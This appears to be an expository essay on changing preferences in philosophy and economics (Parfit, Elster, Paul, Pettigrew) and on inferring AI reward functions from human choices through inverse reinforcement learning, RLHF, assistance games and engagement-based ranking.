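Children may also prefer to copy whatever is common, which puts less common traits at a disadvantage. Bowles shows that such conformism can preserve a trait even when people with the other trait do better materially. He cites Robert Edgerton's comparison of African farmers and herders, in which herders generally valued independence more than farmers did. But farmers in mainly herding tribes valued it almost twice as much as those in mainly farming tribes, so farmers' values seem to have depended on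 the people around them as well as on their own work.

In Bisin and Verdier's model, the gap between East and West Germans should shrink if children copy adults from the whole country, but can last much longer if they copy mainly their neighbours. The model takes as given that parents want their children to resemble them, so it doesn't make every preference endogenous.

Families differ in many ways at once, so the effect of upbringing on preferences is hard to tell from surveys. Kosse and colleagues reported in 2020 that a randomized mentoring programme made children more prosocial, meaning more inclined to help and share with others. Because chance decided which children got a mentor, differences between their families can't easily explain the result. The result could still reflect a change in the children's beliefs rather than their preferences, since a child with a kind mentor may come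 to expect more kindness from other people.

### Judging a policy that changes what people want

Suppose 40 of a country's 100 voters want a generous welfare state, and living under one for a generation would raise that number to 60. A majority would then prefer whichever system they had lived under. The government should reject the welfare state if it goes by existing preferences, which are 60 to 40 against, but introduce it if it goes by the preferences that would result, which are 60 to 40 in favor.

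A policy can also change people's preferences so that some of its supporters no longer favour it. Bowles describes villages in the Peruvian highlands where households owed the community labour on roads and irrigation. As villagers left to work in distant mines, they began to send cash instead, and the shared work eventually declined. If 60 of 100 villagers had wanted to replace the work with cash, but only 40 were glad of it ten years later, the change would have had majority support under the villagers' existing preferences but not under the preferences that resulted from it.

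Bowles argues that the public has an interest in how people acquire their preferences, even when this happens through private deals. An honest person benefits strangers who never paid for that honesty, so a market that makes people less honest does harm that its prices don't reflect. But to take such harm into account, a government has to judge some preferences better than others, which liberal economists and philosophers have long been reluctant to do.

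Before taking on that problem, a government needs to know whether the policy would change voters' preferences or only their beliefs. Suppose the 20 voters who switched had always wanted the same things, but learned that the welfare state cost less than they feared. The later vote would then be the better guide, because those voters knew more when they cast it. If they had instead come to care more about equality, better information would not be a reason to give their later vote more weight than their earlier one.

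## Which preferences should count when a person changes

A person who expects to change has the same problem as the voters deciding on a welfare state. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Cheragh, who has had a great novel in mind for five years. If she writes the novel, writing it will raise her literary standards, the book will fall short of them, and she'll wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she'll keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

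Many economists and some philosophers think that a choice is good for someone if it satisfies her preferences. To advise Cheragh, they have to say which ones. By her present preferences, she should write the novel. By the preferences she'll have afterwards, she'll have chosen wrongly whatever she does. (This isn't present bias, because Cheragh's standards themselves change.)

### Desires a person no longer has

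In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests the idea that people should do whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole lives. Suppose that for fifty years a man pays into a fund to save Venice, and his two strongest desires are that Venice survive and that he be one of the people who save it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. Parfit asks whether the man still has a reason to pay.

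Some desires are conditional on the person still having them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she still feels like swimming then. But the donor wanted Venice saved even if he later stopped caring. If his past desires count as much as his later ones, and strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of wanting to save Venice may outweigh anything he'll want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying, even though he no longer wants to continue.

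A common reason for saying that people should provide for desires they don't have yet is that the timing of a desire doesn't matter. Anyone who ignores past desires just because they are past has given up that principle.

Alternatively, the donor may have changed his mind about what is worth wanting, and people can reasonably ignore desires based on judgements they now reject. Parfit finds this plausible but points out that it applies to the future too. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he thinks those later values are worthless, he can ignore them, and needn't worry about signing petitions that will embarrass him in middle age.

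This reply also doesn't cover desires that fade without any change of mind. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, whatever he might want later. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry.

Parfit concludes that people must give priority to the values and ideals they now accept. Someone might object that it is arrogant for people to assume that their present values are right. Parfit replies that this doubt, if justified, gives them as much reason to defer to other sensible people as to their own future selves.

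People sometimes try to decide in advance which of their preferences will count. *Parfit and the Russians* discusses Parfit's case of a young socialist who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise not to consent if he changes his mind. If he later asks her to consent, she can't easily dismiss the request as a moment of weakness, since he may have thought about it as carefully as he did when he was young.

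Other apparent changes may not be real. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who values facing death without religion but is so terrified on his deathbed that he wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and fear is making it hard for him to act on them. Brenda, by contrast, converts after standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* every day of a trip to Rome. She has a car accident on the way home and asks for a priest as she is dying. It seems fine for her to go by her new values, even though she has held them for only a few days.

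### Sour grapes

The cause of a change can also make people doubt whether the new preference should count. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster asked why a society should go by what people want if they have come to want only what they can get. If Aesop's fox no longer wants the grapes he can't reach, going without them is no loss by his own preferences. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

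Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, he has in mind a process that people aren't conscious of, which relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He separates it from several similar changes:

- **Mistakes.** A fox who thinks that sweet grapes are sour has a false belief, and one grape would correct it. A fox who has merely stopped wanting grapes isn't wrong about anything.
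- **Learning.** Someone who has tried both city and country life and prefers the city should still prefer it after moving back to the country. If her preference switches every time she moves, she is just getting used to wherever she lives.
- **Character planning.** A Stoic or a Buddhist may deliberately train herself to want what she can have. She tends to do this by finding more to like in what she has, while the fox runs down what he can't get.

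Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, adds that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, but sour grapes does not. For example, the fox may still love sweet fruit, which doesn't fit with his indifference to grapes.

Philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum have applied the idea to people living in poverty or under oppression. Suppose a woman eats less than her husband and sons and says she doesn't want more. An observer might decide that her preference is defective and that satisfying it does her no good. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warns that this judgment can be disrespectful, because it treats deprived people as though they couldn't think for themselves. The woman may want more food but have decided that it isn't worth a quarrel with the people who support her. Her choice shows that she prefers this arrangement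 to her alternatives, but she might still accept a better one.

Khader argues that if a preference is bad for someone's basic flourishing and she formed it in bad conditions, outsiders have reason to suspect that she would give it up in better ones. But they should check this with her rather than assume it.

Others doubt that unconscious adaptation is a defect. In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) responds to the philosopher Ben Colburn, who argues that preferences are defective if they come from influences a person can't be aware of. Bruckner thinks Colburn's argument doesn't show anything wrong with them. Ruth may never have noticed that she loves Thai food because her mother cooked it, and that hardly seems a reason to disregard her taste. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that if such preferences are a problem, it is not because they are adaptive. This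 seems right about the hungry woman, since hunger is bad for her however she came to accept it. But the history of her preference still matters as evidence. If she learned to refuse food when there was none to spare, her refusal is weak evidence of what she would want if there were plenty.

### Choosing an experience one can't imagine

Sometimes people choose to do things that they know may change what they want. The philosopher L. A. Paul's main example is having a first child. The argument in Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, runs roughly as follows:

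1. People are supposed to decide whether to have a child by asking what it would be like for them.
2. To decide rationally in this way, they need at least a rough value for what each option would be like.
3. Nobody can know what having a first child is like before having one.
4. So they can't give that experience even a rough value.
5. So they can't decide rationally in this way, whether they choose to have a child or to remain childless.

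To support the third step, Paul uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see red. Paul calls such an experience *epistemically transformative*. An experience that also changes a person's core preferences is *personally transformative*, and for most people having a child is both.

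The usual rules for choosing under ignorance don't help, because they require knowing the value of each outcome, even though they don't require probabilities. For instance, the *maximin* rule recommends the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and a person can't identify that option without knowing how bad each outcome would be. But Paul's conclusion applies only to decisions based on what parenthood would be like. Someone could still decide on moral grounds, for example.

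Pettigrew replies that a person can be uncertain about her own utilities just as she can be uncertain about the weather. Suppose Ruth learns that 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10, on a scale where remaining childless is 0 for her. If she has no reason to think she is unusual, her expected utility from having a child is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, so she should remain childless. She can work this out without knowing what being a parent is like.

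Paul objects that Ruth would be alienated from a decision made this way, because she would be leaving her own perspective out of it. Pettigrew answers that Ruth uses the statistics only as evidence about her own values. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that rational decisions must rest on knowledge, and Ruth can't rule out belonging to a group with different odds. If the figures for parents like Ruth were 10%, 60% and 30%, her expected utility would be 3.6 and she should have the child. But patients choose treatments on similar evidence, and few people would call all of those choices irrational.

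*Expecting the Unexpected* questions the fourth step, arguing that similar experiences can give people partial knowledge of what a new one is like. Paul thinks looking after a niece is too different from having a child of one's own. She is probably right that looking after a niece leaves out a lot, but her argument requires that people can't give parenthood even a rough value, which is harder to believe.

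Paul suggests that people should choose based on whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew objects that this ignores most of what matters to them, including how much they would enjoy that life.

Even reliable testimony has a problem, because it comes from people who have already changed. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, imagines someone whom Dracula has invited to become a vampire, and whose undead acquaintances all say she should. They may be right that she would love it, but only once she had a vampire's tastes. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, makes the related point that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the perspective of one time in her life and unobjectionable from another.

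### Giving each self a weight

Pettigrew proposes to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a decision together. The utility of an outcome is a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome would give it:

U(outcome) = α₁U₁(outcome) + α₂U₂(outcome) + …

The weights α₁, α₂ and so on add up to 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the person averages over them using only her present beliefs. Pettigrew thinks her other selves can't complain about this, because everyone wants beliefs to be accurate and her present beliefs are her best estimate of what is true. He thinks they could complain if she used only her present utilities.

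Suppose Ruth can either take a demanding career or have a child, but not both. She expects to rate these lives as follows:

| | Ruth now | Ruth later, if she chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Career | 10 | 9 |
| Parenthood | 4 | 12 |

Let w be the weight of Ruth's present self and 1 − w the weight of her later self. The career is worth 10w + 9(1 − w) = 9 + w, and parenthood is worth 4w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 8w. The career ranks higher only if 9 + w > 12 − 8w, which means w > 1/3. If both selves have equal weight, the career ranks higher, 9.5 to 8. If her present self has a quarter of the weight, parenthood ranks higher, 10 to 9.25. The later parent's opinion of the career doesn't matter, because that parent won't exist if Ruth takes the career.

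This is better than choosing whatever a person will later be glad of. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. If she conceives now, she'll love that child and won't wish she had waited, but that seems a terrible reason not to wait. Suppose she now rates conceiving at once 2 and waiting 9, and would later rate either life 10. Her later ratings are equal, so giving her present ratings any weight favours waiting.

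Pettigrew also thinks that people may give weight to their past selves, especially when those selves made sacrifices from which they now benefit. Suppose Ruth trained for the career for years, and her past self rated it 10 and parenthood 2. If her past, present and later selves have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the career is worth 9.4 and parenthood 8.4. Her present self still has a third of the weight of her later self, as it did when parenthood won, so the result changes because her past self now counts. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew compares giving weight to a past self to a student taking her late grandmother's wishes into account because her grandmother worked hard to educate her.

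The threshold of 1/3 depends on measuring all the selves' utilities on the same scale, but the unit and zero of each utility function are arbitrary. The later parent's utilities would describe her preferences equally well if 4 were subtracted from each of them, but parenthood would then be worth 8 − 4w and the career would score higher whatever the weights.

One way to match the scales is to set each self's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But then Ruth could raise the utility of an ordinary day just by imagining a more horrible worst outcome. Another way is to look for things she values as much as before, such as a flavour of ice cream. But Pettigrew argues that utilities belong to complete outcomes, and if Ruth comes to value parenthood more, she'll assign a higher utility to every complete outcome in which she is a parent, whatever ice cream she eats.

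He therefore suggests comparing differences. The later Ruth might judge that the value she places on parenthood has risen by as much as the gap she used to see between parenthood and some even better career. If that gap was 8 on her old scale, parenthood has gone from 4 to 12. A second such judgement is enough to fix the whole scale. People can perhaps make these judgements looking back, but Ruth has to predict them before she has a child, which brings back Paul's problem.

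### Acting for a value one doesn't have yet

Some changes of values don't depend on a single decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of love, which can change people little by little. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people often work towards a new value gradually. Her example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to appreciate classical music, though so far it mostly bores her.

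Callard argues that the student can't fully explain her reason for listening in terms of what she values now. She may promise herself chocolate if she stays awake, but that isn't why she is taking the class. She has some idea that music is worth more than she can yet appreciate, and expects to understand why only when she has learned to hear it. Callard calls such a reason *proleptic*, meaning that it anticipates a value the person hasn't fully acquired.

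Stigler and Becker would say that the music student is building skill to serve tastes she already has. Pettigrew's model would assign weights to the preferences of her present and later selves. Callard thinks both descriptions leave out the effort the student puts into becoming that later self. The student doesn't regard her future love of music as someone else's preference that she has to accommodate, and she will think she has failed if she never acquires it.

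This seems true of the way many people come to love difficult things, and it distinguishes aspiration from sour grapes, where people change without trying to. But an aspirant can be wrong about the value she is working towards. A recruit to a cult may also feel that he has only begun to see how good life in the cult is.

### How economists measure welfare without a stable ranking

Economists who advise governments have usually judged policies by people's own preferences, partly out of what Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's work, describes as humility about other people's interests. This standard is hard to apply when a policy changes those preferences. One test of a *nudge*, which steers people towards an option without removing the others, is whether they approve afterwards. But as Pettigrew notes in a later paper on nudges, they may approve only because the nudge led to an experience that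 changed their values.

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2013) argues that economists can still measure progress if preferences are adaptive in his sense, which is roughly that people come to favour what they have. Suppose Ruth prefers a house whenever she lives in a flat, and a flat whenever she lives in a house. Each move is an improvement by her preferences at the time, but after two moves she is back where she started. If she instead comes to like each new home more, she won't want to move back. He proves that, under some technical conditions, adaptive preferences rule out longer cycles too, so economists can assign every situation a number that rises with each improvement. This makes progress consistent, but it doesn't show that the changes are good for people, since the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach also has adaptive preferences.

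Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid choosing between a person's conflicting preferences. They rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose Ruth takes fruit or cake in a cafeteria, whichever is in front, but never takes a stale sandwich when either is there. Fruit and cake both rank above the sandwich, but neither ranks above the other.

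This ranking can't contain a cycle among three options if the person also chooses from all three together. Suppose fruit ranked above cake, cake above the sandwich, and the sandwich above fruit. Whichever of the three she chose, an option ranked above it would have been available, which the definition rules out.

However, the ranking can be very incomplete. If Ruth takes fruit at 99 lunches and cake at one, with both available every time, it does not rank either as better for her. It also does not rank a career against parenthood for a person who would choose the career before having a child and parenthood afterwards. Economists could use only the choices from one period, but then they would have to decide which period counts. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, such as leaving out choices made by mistake, but economists then need a way to recognize mistakes.

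Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this *preference purification* and object that it treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes errors. Economists have no psychological account of how this inner agent forms its preferences, and assume that they are consistent. Suppose Ruth's choice between fruit and cake depends on which is in front. Even with better information and more self-control, she might still like both and have only their position to decide between them.

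*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on *structural rationality*, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. Economists could ask what Ruth would prefer if her attitudes were coherent. But always choosing fruit and always choosing cake are both coherent, so economists would need to find something else in her attitudes that favors one over the other. Purification also can't settle which preferences should count when a person's values really change. Ruth may be well informed and perfectly consistent both before and after having a child, yet prefer different things.

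In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), the economist Robert Sugden proposes measuring people's opportunities instead of how well their preferences are satisfied. He argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent. A cafeteria with both fruit and cake gives Ruth more opportunity than one with only fruit, and nobody has to decide which she really prefers to make that comparison.

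This is a good answer to officials who want to correct other people's choices, but some people want fewer options. The smokers who tore up dollar bills were trying to make smoking harder for themselves. Opportunities can also be hard to compare. A menu of fruit and cake offers more than a menu of fruit, but not clearly more than a menu of fruit and soup. And giving each person an extra option can eventually take a different option away from everyone, as cash payments did with shared work in Bowles's Peruvian villages.

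## Learning an AI system's objective from human choices

Suppose a developer wants to train an AI assistant to order Ruth's meals. Many training methods require a *reward function*, a numerical score that the system learns to maximize. Ruth can't write one down, so the developer tries to infer it from her choices, much as economists since Samuelson have inferred preferences.

### From choices to a reward

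*Reinforcement learning* starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores highly. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, defined the reverse problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Suppose Ruth always walks past a pizzeria five minutes from home to reach a Thai restaurant ten minutes from home. If her behaviour is optimal, Thai food must be worth at least five extra minutes of walking to her. An assistant that has learned this can still help when her usual route is closed and copying it no longer works.

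Many reward functions fit the same walk. Even one that scores every outcome zero fits, because someone who cares about nothing has no reason to prefer another walk. Economists avoid the same problem with purchases by assuming that people prefer more food to less. The developer therefore needs another rule for choosing among the reward functions. To learn from walks on many evenings, the developer also has to assume that the same reward function produced all of them.

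People don't always choose what is best for them, so later methods allow for mistakes. The most common model, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is *Boltzmann rationality*, in which the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

U(c) is the expected utility of c, and the sign ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With only two options, the formula becomes

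P(a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β[U(a) − U(b)]))

If β is 1 and Thai scores one point more than pizza, Ruth picks Thai 73% of the time. If it scores 2.2 points more, she picks it 90% of the time. But β = 2 and a gap of 1.1 would also give 90%, so a developer can't tell from her choices alone how much she prefers Thai and how carefully she chooses. Developers usually set β to 1.

The formula also implies that adding an option never changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the others. Suppose Ruth picks a Thai restaurant and a pizzeria equally often, and an identical pizzeria opens next door to the first. The formula then predicts that she will eat Thai only a third of the time, though she would presumably still eat it half the time.

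*Reward modelling* applies the pairwise formula to direct comparisons. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, had people compare short clips of a system's behaviour, and trained the system on a reward function fitted to their answers. Chatbot developers do the same with pairs of responses, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A neural network scores each response, and training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability of the annotator's choice, calculated from the scores. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred response scored one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scored one point lower. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

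Here the assumption of one fixed reward means that the reward is the same for everyone and does not change from day to day. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) observes that most RLHF methods treat the comparisons as coming from a single reward function, so they treat disagreement between annotators as noise.

### Acting while unsure what someone wants

An *assistance game* doesn't require the developer to settle on a reward function before the assistant starts work. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes one in which a person and a machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with probabilities over the possible rewards and updates them as it watches the person act.

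Suppose an assistant is ordering dinner for Ruth and puts a 60% chance on her wanting Thai and 40% on pizza. The right meal is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking her first reduces the value by 0.1. Ordering Thai without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, while asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If it were 97% sure she wanted Thai, ordering without asking would be worth 0.94, so it should just order. A chatbot trained only to give single responses that are rated highly has much less reason to ask.

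The assistant doesn't know the reward, but the reward is still fixed. The 2016 paper contrasts "static reward parameters" with a changing world. This assumption matters if Ruth's tastes change. Suppose the assistant begins with even odds and assumes that Ruth picks her favourite 90% of the time. Each Thai dinner multiplies by nine the odds that she prefers Thai, and each pizza divides them by nine. If she eats Thai on 20 Fridays and then switches to pizza, the odds take another 20 Fridays to return to even. If the assistant instead allowed a 5% chance each week that her favourite had switched, it would favour pizza after two pizza dinners.

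For years researchers could solve only toy versions of these games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. To train the assistant, the researchers needed a model of how people act on their goals, which they based on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Each participant was assigned a particular house to build, so nobody could change their mind about what they wanted. More recently, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gave efficient methods for both the person and the assistant to learn over repeated rounds.

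### What a pooled record hides

Now suppose Ruth chooses between salad and chips twice a day. In the morning she picks salad 90% of the time, and in the evening 10%. With β set to 1, the gap between the two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds:

| | Picks salad | Fitted gap (salad minus chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 90% | ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.2 |
| Evening | 10% | ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9) = −2.2 |
| Both together | 50% | ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0 |

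A developer who pools the two halves gets a fitted reward gap of zero, which implies that Ruth is indifferent, although she never is. More data of the same kind only makes that estimate more precise. The estimate also depends on when the developer records the choices. If three quarters of them come from mornings, the pooled rate is 70% and the fitted gap is 0.85.

A developer can fix this by giving the model the time of day, provided they guessed that it mattered and recorded it. One stable reward function can then score salad in the morning and salad in the evening separately, just as an economist can treat the last apple as a different option.

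Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the day of the week, the annotator's identity, or the instructions the annotator received. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted scores rank options by the average share of comparisons each one wins. This is a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

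The rule can give odd results. Suppose Ruth ranks salad above soup and soup above chips on 60% of days, and soup above chips and chips above salad on the other 40%. Salad wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Soup wins 40% of the time against salad and always against chips, for an average of 70%. The learned reward therefore puts soup first, even though she prefers salad to soup on most days. Soup may be a sensible compromise, but nobody decided on it, and salad would have come first if the developer had never asked about chips.

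If the same percentages describe 100 annotators instead of Ruth's days, some of them have a reason to lie. The 60 who like salad best could claim to prefer chips to soup, which would cut soup's average to 40% and put salad first.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer an option. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from the information and 20% gain 20, the average effect is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the reward model learns to give answers that mention it a lower score. In their model, where each person always picks the option they prefer at the time, no method that uses only comparisons can recover average utility in every case.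 It can be recovered in some cases, such as when factors the reward model doesn't observe add the same kind of random variation to every option.

They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the pairs by which response was more helpful and half by which was more harmless, and the reward model didn't know which was which. The researchers then checked how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a chatbot into harmful answers:

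| Trained on | Preferred the harmful response | Correctly judged helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They also trained models that give each response a range of possible scores instead of one number. In one version, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the pooled data. A developer can take a drop like that as a sign that something is missing, but can't tell from it what is missing. In another version, judging each response by the bottom of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness.

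Checking a model against overall percentages may not reveal the problem. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups, one that picks option A 80% of the time and one that picks it 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' rates would still match the overall rate of 50%. Similarly, a model that predicted salad for Ruth's evenings and chips for her mornings would pass the same check.

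### The same choices from different wants

Even a developer who records the time of day has to decide how to interpret Ruth's choice of chips in the evening. She may like chips better at night, in which case the assistant should order them. Or she may still want salad but be too tired to resist chips, in which case she might prefer an assistant that kept them out of the house.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how deep this problem goes. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns wants into actions, mistakes included. They then suppose that an observer knows everything Ruth would do in every situation. Any reward function at all still fits, if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. For instance:

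- Ruth wants exactly what she does, and always picks the best option.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst option.
- She wants nothing, and just follows a fixed routine.

The noisy-choice formula has the same ambiguity. If we change the sign of both β and U, every probability stays the same, so the choices of someone who tends to pick what she likes also fit someone with the opposite tastes who tends to pick what she dislikes. Developers rule out the second reading by assuming that β is positive.

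Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can easily compute Ruth's behaviour from them. So their description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone.
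2. Each of the three absurd explanations is just a description of her behaviour plus a few lines of code, so all three are close to the shortest possible.
3. A sensible explanation has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Her behaviour doesn't contain that information, so the explanation is probably longer.
4. Reversing the sign of both the sensible reward and its planner takes very little extra code. So the exact opposite of what Ruth wants is about as simple as the truth.

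The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the third step is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the fourth step is a serious problem by itself, since an assistant that couldn't tell what Ruth wants from the opposite would be useless. Watching her for longer wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes complete knowledge of her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make reasonable use of limited time and mental effort, which would make it very unlikely that Ruth carefully works out the worst option every time. This seems a good candidate for the kind of assumption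 Armstrong and Mindermann call for, so it doesn't refute them. Asking Ruth what she wants also requires assuming that she is sincere and knows the answer.

Developers want to know how wrong their assumptions about behaviour can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) derives exact conditions for the standard models of behaviour. Repeated lapses are especially troublesome for the noisy-choice model, which assumes that mistakes are occasional. If Ruth gives in to chips on nine evenings out of ten, a developer using this model would infer that she strongly prefers chips.

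### When people keep scrolling

Social media companies learn from users' choices on a very large scale. Their ranking systems predict what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and show more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably have been right to refill it.

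In their model, a user has a reflective side that decides whether a visit is worthwhile and an impulsive side that sometimes moves on to the next item automatically. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side until she has had enough, and nothing after that. W is the value of whatever else she could be doing, q is the chance after each item that she still wants more, and p is the chance that impulse carries her to the next item anyway. If she visits, then on average

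number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 1.4 and W is 1. The platform sees only the first column of results:

| Content | Items per visit | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 4/5, p = 0) | 5 | 2 |
| Holds her real interest longer (q = 5/6, p = 0) | 6 | 2.4 |
| Harder to stop (q = 4/5, p = 1/2) | 6 | 1 |
| Harder still (q = 4/5, p = 2/3) | 7 | 0 |

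Two of these changes lengthen a visit from five items to six, but one helps her and the other halves her benefit. If the platform keeps making its content harder to stop, visits get longer until p passes 2/3, when she decides the site isn't worth opening and quits. Even a platform that cared only about her welfare would make this mistake if it measured her welfare by time spent. Kleinberg and colleagues add that harder-to-stop content can also be more enjoyable, so a little of it may do her good.

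The model measures the user's welfare by the preferences of her reflective side. That is a normative assumption, and a reasonable one for someone who regrets how she spent her evening. But the model doesn't show how often real users are in this position.

Some evidence comes from an audit of Twitter, before it became X. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. These are the differences between the ranked tweets and the newest ones, in standard deviations:

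| | Difference |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| User wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet attacks a political out-group | +0.24 |
| User feels better about the political out-group | −0.17 |

In its own experiments, Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking than without it. So the ranking raised use of the site while selecting political tweets that people said they wanted less. For tweets overall, users slightly preferred what the ranking chose, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is a poor guide in general. The audit also compared two lists of tweets and didn't record which tweets each participant would have clicked on.

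The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by what that person said they wanted. The new lists had less anger and fewer partisan attacks overall, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side fell, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People may want such a list even on reflection, so a feed that follows stated preferences isn't necessarily less divisive. However, the roughly 20 tweets available for each person may have included few civil ones from the other side.

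### Personal and changing preferences

Many recent methods give each user their own reward function. One common design learns a few base rewards from many people and then a set of weights for each person:

Ruth's reward = w₁ × healthiness + w₂ × saltiness + …

A handful of comparisons may be enough to estimate her weights. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses a version of this design in which the system learns base rewards instead of using named qualities. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) surveys other methods, including some that choose the most informative questions to ask and one that builds a reward function from a conversation with the user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users help a system find the best option for each of them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that most RLHF systems still learn one shared reward model, which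 favours the majority.

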